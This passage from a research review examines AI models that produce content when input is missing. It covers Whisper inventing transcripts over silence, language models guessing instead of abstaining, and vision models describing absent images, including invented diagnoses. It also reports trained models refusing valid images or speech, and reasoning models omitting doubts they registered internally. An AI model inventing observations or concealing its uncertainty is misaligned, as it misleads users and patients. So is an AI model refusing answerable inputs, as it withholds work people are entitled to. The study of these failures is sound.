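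Barański and colleagues propose a further check before deleting a suspect phrase. A second program matches the sounds of the phrase to the recording and looks for a poor fit or unnatural timing, such as a "thank you" that lasts eight seconds. This could keep some real remarks from being deleted, but it requires the original audio and more computing.

### Settings that other software leaves out

Whisper's silence check is part of OpenAI's program for running the model, so it may be missing when a company runs the model on other software. The serving program vLLM has no setting for the no-speech threshold, the log-probability threshold or the compression limit. According to *Speech to Text APIs*, vLLM's detailed response format also does not currently support the no-speech probability, so a customer cannot rebuild the check from the response. Cloudflare, which hosts Whisper, offers these settings,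 with OpenAI's usual values as defaults.

Voice activity detectors and phrase lists are separate programs that a developer can place before or after any recogniser, so Zolkepli goes too far in arguing that they disappear along with these settings. But his main point, that a change to the model's own weights works wherever the model runs, is a good reason to look for such a change.

### Retraining a few attention heads

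Wang and colleagues built Calm-Whisper by changing only a small part of large-v3's decoder. An attention head determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 such heads for the text written so far, numbered 0 to 19. The team switched off the heads one number at a time, apparently in every layer at once, and ran the model on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises.

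Switching off head 1 reduced the emission rate, which counts any output, by more than 30%. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced it from 99.97% to 24.10%, but also raised the word error rate on clear read English from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off a fourth head as well raised the emission rate to 28.91% and the word error rate to 15.87%.

The heads evidently interact, since the rate was 70.03% with heads 1 and 11 both switched off, higher than with only head 1 off. The team also calls twelve heads robust to noise because the rate rose when it switched them off. That is weak evidence, because the rate was already 99.97% and could rise by only 0.03 points. The numbering may also mislead, since head 1 in one layer may not do the same job as head 1 in the next.

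The team retrained the three heads instead of leaving them switched off, using 105 hours of noise and music with an empty transcript as the correct answer for every clip. After five passes through the data, the emission rate was 15.51% and the word error rate was almost unchanged at 2.19%. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. On harder recordings of read English, the word error rate rose only from 4.07% to 4.13%.

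When the team retrained the entire decoder on the same clips for three passes, the emission rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%, which made the model useless for transcription. Training only three heads avoided this, perhaps because the rest of the decoder kept its original abilities.

The 15.51% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tested the model on UrbanSound8K, which it had also used to choose the heads and the length of training. The training sounds came from other collections, though. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala could not repeat the test because the team has not released the model.

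### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier on the encoder's activations, which are its numerical summaries of the sound. The classifier could partly predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's silence check. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. For large-v3, it turned each activation's 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, only 50 of which were nonzero at each moment.

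A classifier using these features ranked pairs of clips correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for one using the original activations. Using 50 to 100 features gave nearly the same result as using them all. Later encoder layers gave better predictions than earlier ones.

The sound reaches the decoder only through the encoder, and the team switched off random sampling. Some difference in the encoder's output must therefore explain why one clip gets past the check and another does not. The useful finding is that a weighted sum of a few features captures much of that difference, which suggests changing those features directly. This is called steering:

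$$\mathbf z'=\mathbf z+\alpha\,\mathbf s\odot\bar{\mathbf z}.$$

Here $\mathbf z$ is the list of features, $\bar{\mathbf z}$ holds their usual sizes, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The list $\mathbf s$ has −1 for each selected feature linked to getting past the check, 1 for each selected feature linked to rejection, and 0 for all others. If a feature linked to invention has a usual size of 0.2 and the strength $\alpha$ is 5, the program subtracts 1 from it. The autoencoder then turns the list back into an activation.

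The team changed ten features in large-v3, in either the last encoder layer alone or two layers.

| Test | No steering | Layer 32 | Layers 26 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips that got past the check | 86.9% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Word error rate, clear read English | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Word error rate, harder read English | 4.0% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 10.5% | 39.3% | 66.2% |

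Steering the second layer gained less than two points on non-speech and did much more damage to speech. Even the milder version nearly quadrupled the error rate on Chinese. Part of that damage comes from the autoencoder, which was probably not trained on any Chinese speech. Passing the activations through it without steering doubled the error rate to 21.1%, on average across layers.

These rates also depend on Whisper's silence check, since Aparin and colleagues counted only the clips that got past it. The results therefore do not show that steering would help in software without the check.

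### Removing a direction from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's activations instead. They ran Whisper on 1,200 clips from ESC-50 and compared its internal states on clips that produced text with those on clips it correctly left empty. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then found the few directions in which the two groups differed most. If the rows of $B$ are these directions and $h$ is a decoder state, the program replaces $h$ with

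$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction linked to invention is (1, 0). Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the part along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4). In large-v3, the researchers removed four directions from the 1,280-number states of decoder layer 28.

Removing these directions from every recording also harmed speech recognition, so Whisper first processes the audio normally. If the no-speech probability is at least 0.05, Whisper processes the audio again with the directions removed, and the program discards the text if the new probability is above 0.6.

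The gated method reduced large-v3's emission rate from 44.25% to 8.38% on other ESC-50 clips and from 76.08% to 2.74% on UrbanSound8K. The second result is especially encouraging because the researchers had not used that collection to find the directions. But the word error rate on clear read English rose from 4.06% to 6.17%, and the program discarded about 75 of those 2,620 recordings (2.86%).

The table applies the paper's average rates to an imaginary set of 1,000 segments, 100 of them without speech. The losses are averages over clear and harder recordings of read English.

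| Treatment of large-v3 | Non-speech segments with text, of 100 | Spoken segments lost, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No-speech threshold only | 47 | 0 |
| WhisperX's detector | 5 | 0 |
| Gated projection | 4 | 19 |
| Projection on every segment | 1 | 99 |

The gated method prevents one more invention than the detector but loses 19 more spoken segments. On these figures, a developer who can add an external detector has little reason to prefer the gated method, although the researchers emphasize that it doesn't need one. The detector lost no spoken segments, but that result applies only to clear reading, and whispered speech might reverse the comparison. The researchers also suggest keeping rejected segments for a second transcription or human review, which would make each loss less serious but require more checking.

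The method also depends on the no-speech probability to decide when to change the decoder and whether to discard the text. If a speaker says a few clear words and then pauses, as in the Cinderella recording, the probability for the whole window is likely to be low, so the program will leave the decoder unchanged. Even when it does discard the text, it removes the real words along with the invented ones.

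### Training on noise and on real phrases

Training on non-speech audio with empty transcripts is an obvious remedy, and some developers already do this. Of the five models Zolkepli compared, the one that wrote words least often when no one was speaking was a version of Whisper turbo that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips and 9.3% of voice-free sounds, compared with 59.5% and 80.7% for the original turbo.

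Zolkepli also tested whether the models could transcribe the stock phrases when the audio contained them. The Malay version recovered only 41.1%, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo. The Malay version also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with a repeated unit of speech. He concludes that it had learned a general tendency not to write and could not tell speech from silence.

That conclusion is less certain than he suggests, because the model trained on more than non-speech. It had specialized in Malay, and its accuracy in most other languages had collapsed. The test phrases came from synthetic speech that was 92% non-English, so the specialization could explain much of the poor recovery.

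His own training experiment is a better test. He started with the lexicon of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, kept those that had appeared at least twice, and generated clips of them with text-to-speech programs. After checking that Whisper large-v3 could recognise the phrases, he had 29,112 clips in 83 languages. He trained on 22,845 of them and tested on the other 6,267.

He then trained large-v3 on two mixes of data. Both contained 27,868 clips with an empty transcript, such as noise, music and recordings on which Whisper had invented text. Both also contained 5,801 clips of Malay speech and 2,514 clips of repeated speech. Only the larger mix contained the synthetic phrases, so a model trained on it was trained to write "thanks for watching" when the phrase was spoken and to leave it out over noise.

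Zolkepli tested 33 training configurations, training one model on each of the two mixes in every configuration, for a total of 66 models. In 30 configurations he used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. He varied the rank, the learning rate and the parts of the model that received the matrices. In the other three configurations, he retrained all the weights. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, with 16 clips per step.

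In 31 of the 33 pairs, the synthetic phrases reduced the share of real voice-free recordings for which the recogniser invented words, and in 32 they increased the recovery of spoken phrases. The median changes were a fall of 11.8 percentage points in recordings with invented words and a rise of 18.6 points in phrases recovered.

A model trained on the larger mix usually wrote less over noise than its counterpart, even though the mix contained proportionally less silence. It was trained on roughly 7,500 empty clips, compared with 12,300 for its counterpart. This supports the idea that the model had learned to use the sound to determine whether to write.

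The best-known result comes from one of the two exceptions. The model Zolkepli names as his best was trained on the larger mix at rank 64 with the highest learning rate. It wrote words on one silent clip (2.4%), compared with 26 (61.9%) for the original large-v3. The table compares this pair with a more typical one at rank 16 and the same learning rate.

| Model | Voice-free recordings with words | Phrases recovered | Word error rate, clear English | Mean character error rate, 58 languages |
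|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Rank 64, without synthetic phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Rank 64, with them | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Rank 16, without synthetic phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Rank 16, with them | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

At rank 64, adding the synthetic phrases to the training mix more than tripled the share of voice-free recordings in which the model invented words. But the model trained without them missed nearly half the spoken phrases, so the larger mix gave the better balance between inventing words and missing speech.

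Zolkepli also reports that the synthetic phrases reduced invention in all 30 pairs in which both models kept their word error rate on clear English at or below 4.0%, which he calls the only range anybody would ship. His best model exceeds that limit, at 4.1%. Of the models that were trained with the phrases and stay within the limit, the rank-16 model in the table wrote words for the smallest share of voice-free recordings, 61.1%.

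Zolkepli chose these recordings because large-v3 had failed on them, so almost any change to the model would lower the starting figure of 99.9% somewhat. The comparison within each pair is more reliable, since both models transcribed the same recordings.

The gain came with worse transcription in other languages. The best model's average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, and all 66 models did worse than the original on this test. A few languages that Whisper can hardly transcribe strongly affect the average, so the error rate may have risen less for a typical language. Zolkepli suspects that longer training might fix this, but he has not tried it.

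The test's design may also explain part of the rise in recovered phrases. A text-to-speech program generated the phrases in both the training clips and the test clips, so the models may have adapted to its voices, as Zolkepli acknowledges.

More importantly, the stock phrases may not matter at all. Apart from the Malay clips and the repetitions, the smaller mix contained no speech to transcribe, so the synthetic clips also supplied most of the training in other languages. A third mix, with the same number of ordinary sentences in those languages in place of the stock phrases, would show whether the phrases matter. If it worked as well, developers would only need to balance silence with varied speech.

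Which parts were retrained also mattered. Training the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as well as the attention layers reduced invention in all 15 comparisons on the larger mix. Training the attention layers alone still left words in the transcripts of at least 76% of the voice-free recordings. Wang and colleagues got a large reduction from attention heads alone, but they used different training data, changed only the decoder and tested on other clips, so we cannot tell from the two results which parts are responsible.

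### Scoring silence and speech together

A model that never writes anything would score perfectly on a test that used only non-speech audio. The decoder that Wang's team retrained in full came close to writing nothing, and would win such a test. A fair test must therefore measure, on the same model with the same settings, both how often it writes over non-speech and how much real speech it recovers. The test should also run with and without Whisper's silence check, since many companies run the model without one.

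The test speech has to include the kinds a method is likely to delete. Testing on clear English audiobooks would not have revealed Silero's losses on whispered speech or the harm steering did to Chinese transcription. Short phrases such as "thank you" need a separate score because they are too rare in ordinary recordings to affect the word error rate. The test should also include pauses within speech, since a method that accepts or rejects whole clips may do well on separate clips of speech and noise but fail when one window contains both.

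Zolkepli found that those of his five models that wrote less over silence also tended to recover fewer phrases, with a correlation of 0.63. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and two of the five were the Malay versions. It seems possible to do better on both measures. In the test by Mansoor and colleagues, OpenAI's hosted streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing on the ten clips without speech and left out only 0.4% of the words that the 107 speakers whispered. Ten clips is a small sample, and a model that invented text on a quarter of all such clips would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. OpenAI has not explained how the service avoids inventing text.

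None of the four studies that changed Whisper's weights or activations reports results on disordered speech. Zolkepli collected 187 clips of people with aphasia but gives no scores for them. Jiang and colleagues used disordered speech but measured only what detectors wrongly rejected, not whether a recogniser invented text. A test on aphasia would need to score both the pauses and the words around them. When a speaker searches ten seconds for a single word, that word is short and surrounded by silence, so a model trained to output nothing during silence may well omit it.

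## Abstention when text or images are missing

Abstention means declining to answer. A speech recogniser can abstain on silence only by leaving the transcript empty, but a chatbot or an image model can also reply that it doesn't know or that the picture never arrived. A model that abstains too readily withholds answers it could have given, just as a recogniser made to output less text can miss real speech.

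### When declining pays

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for balancing errors against rejections in pattern-recognition programs that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a general form of the rule, in which a program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

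Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention scores 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-(1-p)\,c=p(1+c)-c.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The table gives the expected score for answering at three penalties.

| Penalty $c$ | Answer only if $p$ is above | Score if $p$ = 30% | Score if $p$ = 60% | Score if $p$ = 95% |
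|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making, but a penalty of 9 can make it better to abstain even when the answer is probably right.

The rule depends on knowing $p$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If a model assigns 95% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will still answer at a penalty of 9 and lose 3 points per question on average.

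Word error rate also rewards some guesses. If somebody spoke a word, leaving it out and writing the wrong word each count as one error, so a guess costs nothing extra. If nobody spoke, a written word counts as an error and an empty transcript doesn't. Let $s$ be the probability that somebody spoke a single word, and $p$ the probability that the recogniser's guess is right if so. Writing the guess leads to $1-sp$ expected errors and writing nothing leads to $s$, so the guess is worth writing only if

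$$s>\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

If a guessed word would be right 90% of the time when speech is present, guessing lowers the expected word error rate only when speech is at least 53% likely. Word error rate therefore rewards recognisers for guessing at masked words and penalises them for writing text over silence, but the penalty applies only if the test recordings contain silence, and most contain very little.

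### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep inventing answers because most tests take no points off for wrong answers. They prove that a model can pick up errors in pretraining, when it learns to predict a large body of text, even if that text contains none. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model do so. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone.

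Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues give three premises for why it often doesn't:

- Most influential tests give no credit for "I don't know".
- Under such grading, the best policy is always to guess.
- Developers choose their data, training methods and models partly by the scores on these tests.

The first premise is well supported. Nine of the ten popular tests the team examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. The second premise follows from Chow's rule with $c=0$. The third is harder to establish, because the paper shows what the tests reward but does not measure how much they shaped any particular model.

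The team proposes that existing tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that a model can work out when to answer. A confidence threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They argue that adding a separate test for invention would not be enough, since a model that abstains would still lose points on all the others.

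One objection is that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model could learn to abstain in tests where abstaining is requested and keep guessing everywhere else. Grading every reply as right, wrong or abstaining also has no category for partly correct or cautious answers. The argument applies poorly to speech recognisers, because the right output for silence is an empty transcript, which already gets full marks.

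The same four researchers tested the effect of different grading in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table compares average scores with and without this safeguard.

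| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer who cared about rankings would leave it out, but it raised every score when the instructions stated a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case they used a different version, which chose the better of two answers and never abstained.

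Stating the penalty also had its own effect. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the instructions mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when they did not. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The experiment shows that different grading would favor a safeguard that already exists. It doesn't show that this grading would lead to models that invent less, because nobody trained a model under it.

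Smaller models may not follow a stated threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that they reacted far more to the mention of abstaining than to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, it changed by at most 4.8 points.

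A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the probability using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions. But when Moon adjusted the probabilities on one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, the program scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering. The weakness of Chow's rule is that it depends on accurate probabilities, and these were wrong for the new questions.

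### Questions that lack necessary information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice when a question can't be answered as asked, for example when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. It collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false assumption, and others have no known answer. The team also made its own questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question.

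The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Another language model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a sample the researchers had labeled by hand. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the 8-billion version.

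Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were based on. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail and then solved the completed problem, much as an analyst might fill an empty cell and treat the value as observed.

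Letting one of these models reason longer raised its accuracy further, but it abstained just as often on one set of problems and less often on another. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers.

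These results give some support to the third premise of Kalai and colleagues. Kirichenko's team also examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers. The evidence on reasoning itself is more limited. It comes from two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Telling models when to abstain improved recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

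The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image, where the model should abstain. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the thing mentioned in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction was ambiguous about which thing it meant. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention.

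*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) distinguishes abstention prompted by a missing answer from a general tendency to abstain. Eight recent models answered multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, once with the correct option present and once with a wrong option in its place. With the correct option present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

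ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct option, which would look excellent in a test made up only of such questions. But it also declined most of the questions it could have answered. A speech test that uses only silence has the same flaw, because it can't show whether a model also outputs nothing when there is speech to transcribe.

### Images that nobody supplied

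In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and put them to models without supplying any images. There are 20 categories, with ten questions in each, including medicine, science, geography and text recognition. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers counted a reply as a mirage if the model described visual details without expressing any doubt or mentioning that it had no image.

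All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When given extra instructions of the kind that tests often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates, so the problem affects reading text as well as describing scenes. Separate rates for text recognition on blank or damaged pages are harder to find.

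The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photo of a mole failed to upload, the patient could still receive a cancer diagnosis.

Models can also score well without the images. MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope pictures, with up to five options per question. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the pictures and 43.8% without them. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more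 than 10% on average, so the wording must give away many of the answers.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question. They suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were there. The added instruction may instead have made it more cautious. In either case, a model that ignores that the image is missing scores higher on a test that counts only right answers than one that takes this into account.

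### A missing fact and a missing input

Chow's rule works well when a model hasn't learned a fact, because its chance of being right is then usually low. When the input is missing, the chance can be high. Suppose the wrist is the broken bone in 80% of the X-rays that people ask about. A model that answers "the wrist" without an X-ray will be right 80% of the time. With a penalty of 1, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so under the rule it should answer. It should decline only if the penalty is above 4.

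If a user asks what an X-ray shows and the model has not received the image, even a correct answer would be misleading, because a doctor would take it for an observation. An imputed value in a data table needs a flag even when it is probably right. The same applies to van Buuren's experiment with shortened paragraphs, in which a model could remember the right answer without having the text. When input is missing, a model should decline to answer if what remains doesn't support one, however likely its guess is to be right.

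One way to check whether the image supports an answer is to ask the question with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that if a system's answers hardly change, it is not using the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to label replies to images that the model did receive, since a model may not use an image it receives.

### Training image models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages as a form of imputation. With $a$ for the answer, $q$ for the question and $v$ for an image, they suppose that a model without an image averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

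$$p(a\mid q,\text{no image})=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv.$$

If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model in effect fills in that image and describes it. The formula is an assumption about what models do, not a measurement. It would explain why Gemini's replies mention so many diseases, since medical images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy.

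Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The team proves that a model which ignores the images can come close to the best possible training loss, and that the difference equals the information the image adds to the question. Compared with reading the images perfectly, ignoring them adds 0.69 nats per answer to the loss if half the images for a yes-or-no question call for "yes", but only 0.33 if 90% do. Training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in them determines what the model should write in such a case. Similarly, speech collections without silence don't determine what a model should write when no one is speaking.

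The researchers therefore added the missing cases. They first trained part of each model to match questions with the right images. They then showed it 3,000 questions in four versions: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The model was supposed to decline to answer the last three. The questions covered ten areas, from chest X-rays to documents and text in street scenes.

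They trained ten open models in 15 runs and tested them on 1,000 other questions. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. The table gives the average of four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
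| Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals, correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A language model judged which replies were mirages, and a comparison with human labels showed that it counted too many. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower, both before and after training.

The main drawback is false refusals. Their rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting point. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate reached 44.3%, and accuracy on correct images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Qwen's accuracy stayed close to its original level, partly because the training also improved its answers.

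Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 questions with images, and ten of the images are black. At Qwen's average rates, the training would prevent about seven invented answers and add about 121 refusals of good images. A simple program that checks for black images would work better, much like a voice activity detector used before a speech recogniser. Such a program couldn't detect that an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient, but the trained model also missed about a quarter of the wrong images of the same kind.

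Instructing the model to abstain caused even more refusals than training it to. In a smaller test, telling the original Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced its mirage rate to 7.0%, but it then refused 38.0% of the correct images. One trained version had a mirage rate of 6.0% and refused 29.2% of the correct images.

### Does the habit carry over to new gaps?

Ahmed and colleagues also trained Qwen on different selections of examples, this time without the initial image-matching stage. The table shows the results on a smaller set of questions.

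| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image, same kind | Mirages, wrong image, different kind | Refusals, correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct images and wrong ones of the same kind | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
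| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on correct images made mirages almost universal, presumably because the model learned to answer whenever it was given an image. Adding black images to the training data solved the problem for black images but hardly helped with wrong ones, because the model had learned to recognise a black image rather than to check whether an image supports the question.

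The row with unanswerable questions is the clearest evidence that a missing fact and a missing input are separate problems. The researchers trained the model to refuse questions that could not be answered from a correct image, but it still produced mirages in 77.3% of cases when the image was black or wrong. Two further runs gave similar results. AbstentionBench provides similar evidence for text, where the early stages of Tülu's training improved abstention on most types of question but worsened it on questions that lacked necessary background.

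Abstention carried over much better to new subjects. When the team left one of the ten subjects out of training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten. On MMStar, a separate question set, the full method reduced the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% without lowering accuracy.

If speech recognisers learn in the same way, training them on clips of noise with empty transcripts might stop them from inventing text over other kinds of noise, but not during a pause within a sentence. Such pauses would need their own training examples.

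Text models can learn to abstain in an equally narrow way. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 75%, it answered 1%. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words," it answered at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same line undid its abstention too.

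Training can also make a model abstain too often. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with the option to abstain could end up abstaining from everything. The fully retrained Whisper decoder similarly stopped transcribing speech.

Partly damaged inputs are even harder, because refusing is right only when the damage hides the answer. Ahmed and colleagues blurred correct images and found that one trained model's refusal rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0%, although it had seen no blurred images in that stage of training. Some of those refusals were probably justified, but to count them, a test would need to record whether a person could still read the answer in each blurred image.
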